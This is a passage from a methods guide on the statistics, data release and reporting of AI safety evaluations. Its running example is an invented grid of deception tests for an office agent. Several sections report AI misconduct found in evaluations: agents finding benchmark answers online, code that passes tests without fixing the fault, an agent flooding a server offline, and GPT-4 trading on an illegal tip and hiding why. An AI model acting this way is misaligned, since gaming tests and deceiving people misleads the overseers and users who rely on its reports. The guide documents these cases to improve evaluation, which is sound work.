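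When the harm is serious, the evaluator should report the worst configuration whatever the average is, along with its failure rate from fresh runs, its estimated share of use, and a description of how a user could end up in it. If nobody can think of how a user could end up in a configuration, it should not be in the grid. The evaluator should decide this before the first run, because dropping a configuration after seeing a 40% failure rate looks like hiding the result.

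### Testing for an effect across the whole grid

For a claim about the effect of a factor, the evaluator can test all the specifications together. In the office-agent example, the question is whether a reason to deceive makes any difference, and the specifications are the 128 differences from 32 matched pairs and four scoring rules. The joint test works as follows:

1. Calculate the 128 differences, their median and the share that are positive.
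2. In each pair, pool the 100 transcripts and randomly label 50 of them as having a reason, keeping each transcript's four verdicts together.
3. Recalculate all 128 differences, the median and the positive share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Find how often the shuffled results are at least as high as the observed ones.

This Python code runs the test on `verdicts`, an array of 0s and 1s covering 32 pairs, 100 transcripts per pair and four scoring rules. The first 50 transcripts in each pair include a reason to deceive.

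```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def summarise(v):
    d = v[:, :50].mean(axis=1) - v[:, 50:].mean(axis=1)
    return np.median(d), (d > 0).mean()

observed = np.array(summarise(verdicts))
shuffled = np.array([
    summarise(np.stack([pair[rng.permutation(100)] for pair in verdicts]))
    for _ in range(10_000)
])
p_values = (1 + (shuffled >= observed).sum(axis=0)) / 10_001
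```

The evaluator should choose the main statistic in advance. The median reflects the size of the effect, and the share of positive results reflects how consistent its direction is.

Keeping the verdicts together matters because specifications that share transcripts are not independent. Suppose the difference is positive in 20 of the 32 pairs and the four scoring rules always agree, so 80 of the 128 differences are positive. If all 128 were independent, at least 80 would be positive by chance only about 0.3% of the time (ignoring ties). But there are only 32 separate results, and at least 20 of them would be positive by chance about 11% of the time.

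A demonstration in the documentation for specr shows how large this error can be. It shuffled the outcomes in an invented data set so that no effect remained, then combined the results of 24 specifications into a z-score of −5.32. If the results were independent, a score that extreme would occur about once in ten million times. Resampling the same rows for every specification, which preserves the dependence between their results, gave a p-value of 0.13.

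The shuffle also assumes that the 100 transcripts in a pair are interchangeable if the reason has no effect. This assumption would be wrong if all the runs with a reason came after a model update. If the runs cover several office tasks, the evaluator should shuffle within each task. A claim about office tasks in general needs a stricter test that treats each task as one unit. *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how agents use outcomes, applied a test of this kind to 48 replicates by randomly reversing the sign of each replicate's whole result. Ten office tasks would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the signs, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.001. With four tasks it would be 1/16, so even a perfectly consistent effect would not reach the usual 5% threshold.

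A small p-value means that the reason matters somewhere in the grid, but not necessarily in every configuration. The test can also miss an effect that is positive in half the pairs and negative in the other half, because the median would be close to zero.

The test does not suit a deception rate on its own. Shuffling the labels of factor A simulates the case where the reason has no effect, but a rate has no labels to shuffle that would simulate an assistant that never deceives. A single confirmed deception already rules that case out. The share of positive rates also means little, because none of the 256 rates can be negative. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a rate should compare it with a limit instead.

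### A model of the whole grid

The joint test gives a verdict on the grid as a whole. To estimate how much each factor matters, and how much the results vary between tasks, the evaluator can fit a hierarchical logistic model. Suppose each configuration's 50 runs cover the same ten office tasks, five times each. For one scoring rule, let *p* be the chance of deception on task *t* in configuration *k*, and code each factor's options as −½ and +½. Then

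log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = μ + α*A* + (β₁*B* + … + β₅*F*) + *A*(γ₁*B* + … + γ₅*F*) + *u*ₜ + *v*ₜ*A* + *w*ₖ.

- μ sets the overall level.
- α is the effect of a reason to deceive, and the β terms are the effects of the other five factors.
- The γ terms are interactions, which let the effect of a reason depend on, say, the wording.
- *u*ₜ makes deception more or less likely on a particular task, and *v*ₜ lets the reason matter more on some tasks than on others.
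- *w*ₖ covers anything else peculiar to a configuration, such as an interaction of three factors.

The last three kinds of term come from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and the software estimates their spread from the data. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so if the assistant deceives in 2% of runs without a reason and 14% with one, the odds rise about eightfold and α is about 2.1. In R, the lme4 package fits the model with a few lines:

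```r
library(lme4)
glmer(
  deceptive ~ reason * (wording + tools + context + budget + user) +
    (1 + reason | task) + (1 | configuration),
  data = runs, family = binomial
)
```

The evaluator should fit it once for each scoring rule, because four verdicts on one transcript are not four observations.

Estimating the spread leads to partial pooling, which pulls each configuration's rate toward the average, like the adjusted estimates in the plotting section, and pulls harder when a configuration has fewer runs. Suppose the average deception rate is 10%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and one configuration measures 60%. The pooled estimate is roughly 23% if that figure comes from five runs and roughly 49% if it comes from 50. The full model pulls each configuration toward the rate that its own options predict, so a high rate shrinks less when those options help explain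 it.

Simpler versions are common. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) analysed safety benchmarks using one random term per prompt to account for repeated answers to the same prompt. Software cannot always fit more complicated versions reliably. Gringras registered a model with a random term for each question, but ran into this problem and used ordinary logistic regression instead, with standard errors that allow for repeated questions.

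The hierarchical bootstrap avoids most of these assumptions. D'Oro and colleagues resample scenarios, then configurations within each scenario, then runs within each configuration, and recalculate the average each time. This gives an interval for the average but does not improve the estimates for individual configurations.

### What HiBayES found

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) introduced software for fitting Bayesian versions of these models to AI evaluations and demonstrated it in three example analyses.

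In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, getting 47% and 84% right. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. This difference comes mainly from the choice of weights, and averaging the two scores would give much the same result as the hierarchical estimate. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that their 95% intervals were wider than the usual standard errors, but a 95% interval is about four standard errors wide. The ordinary 95% interval for the coding score runs from 44% to 50%, and theirs from 44% to 49%.

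The second compared two models on four benchmarks and found the same differences as conventional tests did. Partial pooling corrects little when there are thousands of questions.

The third seems more relevant to safety tests. Four models attempted 165 agent tasks at various levels of reasoning effort, in 11,650 runs. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the work, reports that more reasoning effort improved performance in some models. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a standard binomial model. An assistant that always deceives on a few tasks and never on the others would produce the same pattern.

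A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with ordinary confidence intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On the agent tasks, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. This is a good reason to use hierarchical models when each run is expensive. However, a strong prior belief would also keep the estimates stable, even if they were inaccurate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that priors can be hard to choose. Evaluators should publish their priors and show whether a reasonable alternative changes the result.

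### These tasks or tasks like them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

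An average deception rate is a less certain estimate for similar tasks in general than for the tasks tested. Suppose that in one configuration the office assistant has a deception rate of 20% on half of its ten tasks and never deceives on the rest. With five runs per task, the standard error of the average rate is 4.0 percentage points for those ten tasks and 5.1 for tasks like them. With 1,000 runs per task, the standard error for the ten tasks falls to 0.3 points, but the one for similar tasks falls only to 3.2, because there are still only ten tasks.

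Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Hierarchical statistical models gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%, but whose results varied in ways the averages alone would not show. Compared with logic questions, word problems about tables got more consistent answers when the same question was repeated, but scores varied more from question to question.

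The evaluator has to decide which parts of a grid are samples from something larger. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats questions and prompt wordings as samples, but treats models and temperatures as fixed because people choose them deliberately. In the office-agent grid, the tasks could be a sample, while the two tool formats are fixed. The two wordings are harder to classify, because many wordings are possible but two are far too few to estimate how much they vary. It is safer to treat them as fixed and limit the claim to those two.

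### Where the variation comes from

Variance decomposition divides the variation in results among the choices behind them. Gringras applied it to the safe-or-unsafe results of the scaffold study.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1 |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9 |
| Model | 1.5 |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 77.6 |

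An earlier version, which still included the responses that Gringras later excluded, gave 19.3% for benchmark and 0.4% for scaffold.

Scaffolds can have large effects even though they account for a small share of the variance. DeepSeek's safe rate on TruthfulQA, for example, differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst scaffolds. The share is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the scaffold row, and partly because most of the variance in yes-or-no results comes from the unpredictability of single runs. If the office assistant deceives in 2% of runs without a reason and 14% with one, the reason makes deception seven times as common but accounts for only about 5% of the variance in individual runs.

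The shares also depend on what is in the grid. Without map-reduce, the scaffold share would be close to zero. The benchmark share is large partly because the four tests measure different behaviours and have very different baselines, so this does not mean that choosing a benchmark is 33 times as important as choosing a scaffold.

Splitting variance by source is most useful for deciding what to add next. *Hidden Measurement Error* did this for the variance of a final average rather than of single results, using 141 items from a safety benchmark and three judge models. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of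 five wordings and three judges eight times would cost 120 times as much as the single-judge, single-wording design and cut the standard error by only another 5%. Three judges is a small sample, but the pattern held when any one was dropped. An evaluator of office agents who has money left over might therefore gain more from a third judge than from more repeats.

### Would the models keep their order?

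If an evaluator ranks several models by an overall safety score, readers will want to know whether the ranking would survive a change of scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient estimates this on a scale from 0 to 1. With *S* scaffolds and *B* benchmarks, it is

*G* = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/*S* + V(model × benchmark)/*B* + V(rest)/(*S* × *B*)],

where V is the variance from each source. The coefficient is high if the models differ consistently, and low if each does well on different tests. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups.

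Gringras calculated it in several ways.

| Data | *G* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| After exclusions (main result) | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| After exclusions, with a method that allows missing cells | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |

The earlier version of the study reported the result in the first row, more exactly 0.000 with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that a combined safety score would have zero reliability. The interval did not justify that conclusion because it included values above 0.70, and the estimate rose to 0.25 after Gringras removed the faulty data. The zero was partly the result of a convention. The estimated variance between models was slightly negative, which is impossible for a real variance, and researchers usually replace such estimates with zero, as *Evaluating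 Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) did in a study of essay scoring. Once the numerator is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of benchmarks, so the earlier version projected no improvement even with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks. The revised version projects a coefficient of 0.51 for the same design.

An interval from 0 to 0.88 shows that nobody has yet established the reliability that a release decision would need, which is how the revised paper uses it. It is too wide to show that an overall score is either reliable or worthless. It is wide mainly because the analysis had only five models, so more runs of the same models would barely help. Even the ends of the interval are rough, because Gringras calculated it by resampling those five models with replacement, and an average resample contains only three or four different models.

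A low coefficient also does not necessarily mean the test is bad. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one safety measure had a coefficient of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed. If no model ever deceived anyone, *G* would be zero even though that is a good safety result.

The coefficient depends on what the evaluator is ranking. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks of agents' capabilities. The coefficients were between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves, across scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model coefficients by at most about 0.10, because most of the benchmarks they examined in detail had only two scaffolds. Such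 rankings are therefore much more reliable for a company choosing between finished products than for a researcher who wants to know which model is better in general.

### Showing that a difference is small

An evaluator may want to claim that a choice makes no meaningful difference, for example that the assistant is just as honest with plain-text tools as with JSON. A non-significant result does not support this, because a small study will usually fail to find a difference whether or not there is one. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful difference and requires evidence against it. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

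Gringras used a margin of two points. The pooled effect of the multi-agent scaffold was −0.8 points (95% interval −1.5 to −0.2), which is significantly different from zero but small enough to pass. But only four of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct prompting on a single benchmark passed: ReAct on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy, and multi-agent on the refusal test.

A margin of two percentage points is also generous for rare behaviour. If the assistant deceives in 1% of runs, that margin would allow the rate to triple.

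Luettgau and colleagues suggest another rule, which calls two models equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Small samples make this rule easier to satisfy because they give wider intervals. Suppose one model deceives in 500 of 5,000 runs and another in two of 20. Their intervals are about 9% to 11% and 3% to 30%, so the models would count as equivalent, although the second could be deceiving nearly three times as often. With a fixed margin, the second model would need more runs before the two could be called equivalent.

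Equivalence tests need a lot of data. At a deception rate of about 10%, the full office-agent grid estimates the average effect of tool format to within about 1.7 percentage points. If the true average effect were zero, an equivalence test with a two-point margin would pass only about one time in five. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 7,700 transcripts and cost about $3,080, while a test with a five-point margin would need only about 1,230 transcripts for the same chance. An 80% chance of passing in each of the 32 pairs of configurations separately, with a two-point margin, would take about 247,000 transcripts and cost nearly $99,000.

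## Releasing transcripts, variant code and machine-readable results

A reader who has only the 256 rates from the office-agent example cannot repeat the joint test, which requires each transcript's four verdicts together, or fit the hierarchical model, which requires a record of which task each run came from. They also can't detect a scoring error from the rates. A good release lets an outsider rebuild every point of the plot from the original runs, then change something and see whether the result holds.

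### What the release should contain

This layout would work for the invented example:

```text
office-agent-release/
  README.md           the claim, versions and steps to rebuild the plots
  cells.csv           64 rows, including cells not run
  results.csv         12,800 rows, one per transcript and scoring rule
  exclusions.csv      every run left out, with the rule and the date
  prompts/
    build.py          code that turns six options into a prompt
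    rendered/         the exact first request for each cell and task
  transcripts/        one log per cell
  scoring/
    judges/           instructions and model name for each judge
    human_labels.csv  transcripts that people also graded
  analysis/           code for rates, tests and plots, with package versions
  checksums.txt       one checksum per transcript
```

`cells.csv` has a row for each of the 64 cells, even if the evaluator ran only 16. Each row gives the six options, the dated model name, the dates of the first and last runs, the numbers of runs planned and finished, and a status such as complete, not selected, failed or excluded. Without rows for the missing cells, an outsider can't tell a planned quarter fraction from a full grid with 48 results removed.

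The release needs both the code that builds the prompts and the finished prompts. Outsiders can use the code to write new variants, and the finished prompts show what the model received. In Gringras's bias questions, for example, the answer options were in the data file but missing from the prompts, so someone who checked only the file would have found nothing wrong.

One row of `results.csv` might look like this:

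| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| `cell` | A+B−C−D+E−F− |
| `task` | 4 |
| `repeat` | 2 |
| `model` | provider/model-2026-09-01 |
| `started` | 2026-11-03 14:22 UTC |
| `judge` | first |
| `rating` | 4 |
| `bar` | 3 |
| `deceptive` | 1 |
| `excluded` | 0 |

The cell's name contains its options, so A+ means that the assistant had a reason to deceive and D+ means a long context. The first judge rated this transcript 4 out of 10, which is above the lower bar of 3. Three more rows cover the same transcript under the other scoring rules. A few lines of Python then rebuild all 256 rates:

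```python
import pandas as pd

rows = pd.read_csv("results.csv")
used = rows[rows.excluded == 0]
rates = used.groupby(["cell", "judge", "bar"]).deceptive.mean()
```

The file includes the ratings as well as the verdicts, so a reader who thinks both thresholds are wrong can try a threshold of 5. Excluded runs stay in the file and are marked as excluded, so a reader can include them again.

Before publishing, the evaluator should ask someone who didn't work on the project to rebuild the plot on another computer. The README should answer any question that person has to ask.

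Releases are often incomplete. The abstract of the March 2026 version of Gringras's study promised all code, data and prompts, but the paper's closing statement linked to the code and offered the prompts on request. Review instructions alone changed the scores in that study, so the prompts are part of the result, and readers shouldn't have to rely on the author answering an email years later.

### What transcripts let readers catch

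In a side experiment by Gringras, the scorer misread the word "I" as an answer. Anyone with a released results file could have caught the error by counting the extracted letters, since the questions had only two options, A and B. One agent framework usually replied with a single letter, while the other wrote explanations averaging 765 characters, so the error mostly affected the second and produced most of the 48-point gap between them. Gringras attributes the 15 points that remained after the fix to the form of the responses, not to a difference in safety.

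The main experiment's scorer accepted only letters that the question offered. Gringras wrote the faulty scorer for a side experiment later and under more time pressure, which is a good reason to release the data from side experiments too. In another side experiment, a simple classifier estimated that 39.3% of the answers to sub-questions leaked harmful information, but a closer check lowered the figure to 4.4%. All 47 of the GPT-5.2 answers that the classifier had flagged turned out to be reasoning about how to respond.

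Pass rates can mislead for similar reasons. The UK AI Security Institute studied 6,390 transcripts in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology for not helping. It usually submitted the apology as its answer. These attempts counted as failures, but they don't show that the model couldn't solve the challenges, because it refused to try.

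The same transcripts showed that two models used few reasoning tokens even though the institute had set their reasoning to high. In the office-agent grid, the same fault would make factor E appear to have no effect.

The institute anonymised the models and kept the challenges private, so outsiders can learn from its methods but can't check its findings or tell which model's published scores to doubt.

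The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers to search its older transcripts for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. GPT-5 solved Cybench hacking challenges three times by finding answers online. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software faults, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but instead took the server offline by flooding it with random data. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, but failed attempts were much more common. Removing a few such passes may hardly change a capability score. For a propensity test, the failed attempts also matter, and only the transcripts contain them.

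Transcripts are also useful to people other than the evaluator who made them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI staff learned from other evaluators' transcripts that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The SWE-bench project publishes logs for its leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could look up future fixes in a repository's version history, others could check those logs to see how much this had affected earlier results.

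*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in AgentHarm, a 2025 test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal that the model was in a test. This kind of flaw matters especially for safety results, and other researchers discovered it only later. Anyone with the code can rename the folder, rerun the tasks and see whether the agents behave differently. Researchers couldn't have found the problem or measured its effect from the published rates alone.

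Keyword searches can miss relevant transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of both government institutes and METR, first looked for refusals by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed refusals that were worded differently, so they built a scanner, an AI model with detailed instructions for sorting transcripts into four categories. They recommend checking a scanner against human labels, including labels for transcripts it didn't flag, and checking it again whenever the model behind it changes. A release should include the scanner's instructions and the human labels.

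Their worked example drops empty and incomplete runs before the search. That may suit a search, but a release should include those runs, because crashes can be more common in deceptive runs.

### Shared formats for results

Readers can rebuild one plot from data in an evaluator's own layout, but comparing many evaluations takes a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the MMLU knowledge test because two groups used different software. The project combines a schema (a fixed set of fields for recording results) with a public database. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. In 98% of its rows, the entry did not identify the service that ran the model.

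Every Eval Ever uses a main file and an optional, linked instance-level file. The main file describes one run of an evaluation on one model. It records who ran the evaluation, the model, the settings, and one entry per metric. The instance-level file has at least one line per test sample. For an agent, each line contains the full sequence of messages and tool calls, the score, the token counts and any error.

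The second file helps readers find out why results disagree. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones for each sample. On one benchmark, the official outputs for one model, Pythia, were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. On another, the two versions had no questions in common because a change in the order of the data made the same code select different examples. The total scores alone would not have distinguished these two problems.

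The schema can hold the office-agent grid as 64 main files with four metrics each, but it has no field for a factor or its options. The converter for Inspect logs saves some settings that differ between cells, such as the prompt template and the tools, but the evaluator would have to add the cell's name to a field for additional details. The recommended ID doesn't identify the cell because it contains only the evaluation's name, the model and the time of conversion. The project's validator flags results with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator as likely duplicates, so it would probably flag the 64 cells, though it would still accept them.

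The instance-level file also needs a separate line for each verdict, and each line for an agent must contain the messages. The office-agent transcripts have four verdicts each, so the file would hold every transcript four times. A more serious problem is that the converter for another framework, lm-eval-harness, records a score of zero when it finds no numeric score. In a deception test, zero means honest, so an ungraded run would lower the deception rate.

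OpenEval organises results by test item instead. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it to support their argument, in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, that evaluators should publish item-level data by default wherever law and ethics allow, because a total score can't show whether a test measures what it is supposed to. One of their examples is a test of basic deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When they grouped the questions by how models performed on them, the groups mostly matched the correct answers. The answer was "sheep" for every question in one group and "wolf" for 326 of the 329 questions in another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals a model tends to name.

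A similar analysis of the office agent might show that nearly all the deception occurs in two of the ten tasks, perhaps because both involve an angry client. The 256 rates would not reveal this.

If the 50 runs per cell cover ten tasks five times each, OpenEval would store ten items with 320 responses each. Its published schema gives every response its own system prompt, settings and tools, and keeps the original task separate from the input the model received. One response can carry several scores, each with its judge and grading instructions. This suits a grid because each transcript appears once, with its four verdicts attached.

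| | Every Eval Ever | OpenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | One run of an evaluation | One test item |
| The 64 cells | 64 main files | 320 responses to each of ten tasks |
| Four verdicts on one transcript | Four lines | Four scores in one entry |
| Ready-made converters | Inspect, HELM, lm-eval-harness and many leaderboards | HELM and Open LLM Leaderboard |
| Field for the cell's name | Only under additional details | None |
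| Cells not run | No place for them | No place for them |

An evaluator who uses Inspect will probably find Every Eval Ever easier, because the converter already exists. With either format, the release still needs `cells.csv` to show which cells were never run.

Anyone who analyses these archives should record the version they used. An earlier abstract by Jiang and colleagues put OpenEval at 10 million responses to 155,000 items, and the newer paper gives more than 10.7 million and 160,000. The project's website lists more than 8 million responses to 225,000 items. Every Eval Ever never edits an accepted record. A correction becomes a new record, and the old one stays in place with a link to it.

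### Does publishing a prompt spoil it?

Once a prompt is public, developers may include it in training data, deliberately or by accident. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* examines this risk using a well-known experiment from November 2023. In it, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure, received an illegal tip, often traded on it and then hid the reason. The published data included a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep a test out of training data.

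Aithos wrote 200 variants of the prompt with the same meaning: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each prompt 100 times on each of eight models. The table shows how often the models made the illegal trade.

| Model | Much shorter variants | Published prompt | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
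| Qwen 3 | Near 0% | About 31% | Very low |
| LLaMA 3.3 | Near 0% | Over 85% | High and variable |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mistral, Mistral 3, Qwen 2 | Lower | At or near the peak | Lower |
| LLaMA 2 | Lower | Similar to other prompts of that length | Higher |

Chance can't explain the results for Qwen 3 or LLaMA 3.3. With 100 runs, the standard error of a 31% rate is about 4.6 points. Aithos suggests that these two models had seen the prompt in training and that this created a blind spot around it. In one passage, the article describes both models as nearly perfect on much longer prompts, which contradicts its own results for LLaMA 3.3.

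The way the prompt was selected is a serious alternative explanation to leakage. The original researchers published a scenario that produced the behaviour they were looking for, and a prompt that works unusually well tends to work less well after someone rewrites it. Aithos acknowledges this possibility for the older models. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although Aithos believes it could not have seen the prompt. If the pattern can arise in Haiku without leakage, it is only weak evidence of leakage in Qwen 3.

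Length is another problem, because a much shorter version has less room for the details that put the trader under pressure and may be a milder test even if it describes the same crime. This could explain why Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 almost never traded on the short versions. Qwen 3 also failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the published prompt, which memorising the exact words would not produce, although learning the story might.

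Leakage could also push the results in either direction. A model that has read about GPT-4 making the trade might imitate it, while a developer who knows the test might train the model to refuse. A rise or fall in how often models make the trade is therefore not enough to show leakage.

A better-controlled test would train two copies of an open model, one with the published material and one without, and run all 201 prompts on both. It would be easier to run Qwen 3 on a new, unpublished scenario with the same length, structure and amount of pressure, since this needs no training. If Qwen 3 failed as often on the new scenario as on the original, leakage would be an unlikely cause.

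The study supports testing many variants, whatever the cause. Evaluators would report a rate of 31% for Qwen 3 if they used only the published prompt, but almost zero if they used only a much shorter version.

### Other reasons to hold material back

Published answers can spoil a test even if no model has trained on them. The agents that CAISI caught on Cybench found solutions online during the test. An evaluator can prevent this by blocking internet access, but some tasks need it. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, or making them harder for programs to collect.

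A transcript is dangerous to publish if it shows an agent completing a cyberattack or giving usable instructions for making a weapon, because readers could follow it to do the same. The office-agent transcripts would carry less of this risk, but they could contain private information if the evaluator built the tasks from real emails. Dubois and colleagues recommend filtering out sensitive and personal information when preparing the logs. Companies may also refuse to publish prompts that reveal how their products work.

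Checking transcripts before release costs far more than storing them. At 10,000 words each, the 3,200 office-agent transcripts would take up only about 200 megabytes, but a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,100 hours to read them all. That would cost far more than the $1,280 spent on the runs. In practice, a program would search for names, addresses and passwords, and people would check a sample.

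One worry is that published test material will end up in training data. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter out the material more easily if they know what it is, and that outsiders can check suspicious results against published responses. The first argument depends on developers choosing to filter, and the second helps to detect leakage but not to prevent it. Jiang and colleagues also accept private test sets, checks on who gets access, and release after a fixed delay.

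### Comparing the remedies

An evaluator can usually publish all the verdicts in `results.csv` even when the transcripts have to stay private, because a row such as "task 4, repeat 2, deceptive" reveals almost nothing. Outsiders can then recompute every plotted point and rerun every statistical test, but they need at least some of the transcript text to check whether the verdicts are right. The four main remedies differ in how much of that text they provide.

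| Remedy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back some variants or tasks | Everything about the public part | The private part may behave differently |
| Delay the release | Everything, but later | The model may no longer be available to rerun |
| Limit access to approved people | Everything, for those who get in | The evaluator may turn critics away |
| Redact passages and count them | Most of the text and all the verdicts | The missing passages may be the ones that matter |

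Holding back tasks suits the office-agent example better than holding back cells, because outsiders can still see every configuration. The evaluator could draw three of the ten tasks at random before the first run and keep them private. They would then release the 2,240 transcripts from the other seven tasks and withhold 960.

The private tasks can also help detect leakage. Suppose the original model had a deception rate of 10% on both groups of tasks, and a model trained after the release has a rate of 2% on the public tasks and 9% on the private ones. This would suggest the newer model, or its developer, had learned the published tasks. With only three private tasks, one unusual task could produce the same gap, so an evaluator who wants to rely on this check should keep more tasks private.

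**Delaying the release** works best with a date announced in advance, since an evaluator who sets no date can postpone it indefinitely. The evaluator should immediately publish a checksum for every private transcript. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so readers can later confirm that nobody altered the transcripts in the meantime.

Limiting access is probably the best choice for dangerous material, because researchers can still read the complete text. An outside body should use published rules to decide who gets access, and approved readers should be free to publish criticism without the evaluator's permission.

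Deleting whole transcripts can distort the results. Suppose one cell has 50 transcripts, five of them deceptive, and the evaluator deletes four of the deceptive ones because they contain private data. The deception rate in the released transcripts is then 1/46, or about 2%, instead of 10%. The evaluator should therefore remove only the sensitive passages, label each gap with the type of content removed, such as a name or attack code, and keep all 50 verdicts. The release should also give the number of redacted transcripts in each cell, separately for honest and deceptive runs. If most of the gaps are in deceptive runs, readers can't confirm the most important verdicts themselves, so the evaluator should let an approved outsider read the originals.

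## What reporting standards ask for and what a grid report should add

A data release lets outsiders check an evaluation, but most readers will see only the written report. Several organisations have published guidance on what such a report should contain. All of it is voluntary, and most of it assumes the evaluator will report one final set-up.

### Who issued what

The US government's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, sets out preliminary practices for technical staff who run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST AI 800-3, the report on statistical models, is a separate document (see "Summarising and testing the distribution").

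In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in its *Best Practice*. The document advises outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes propensity tests, the interpretation of results and tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests.

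*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. It comes from researchers at METR, Stanford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute GovAI. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, but the researchers expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity.

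Two other proposals have a wider scope. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the context of an evaluation, such as who carried it out, who paid for it and what access the evaluators had. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website from the EvalEval Coalition, a research group. The site gathers published results and shows what information is missing. It accepts incomplete records and gives no grades.

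The EU's code for developers has the most legal weight. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but not to the products built on those models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act is binding, however, and enforcement of its rules for these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the International Network, the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A grid is one way to provide evidence of external validity, which means that results carry over from the test to real conditions.

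None of these documents gives detailed technical guidance for a test like the invented office-agent example, which measures an agent's propensity and concerns a risk that is neither chemical nor biological. Audit Cards would cover this test but refer evaluators to other literature for technical details.

### What the standards require

The table compares the four finished documents. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by improving the prompt.

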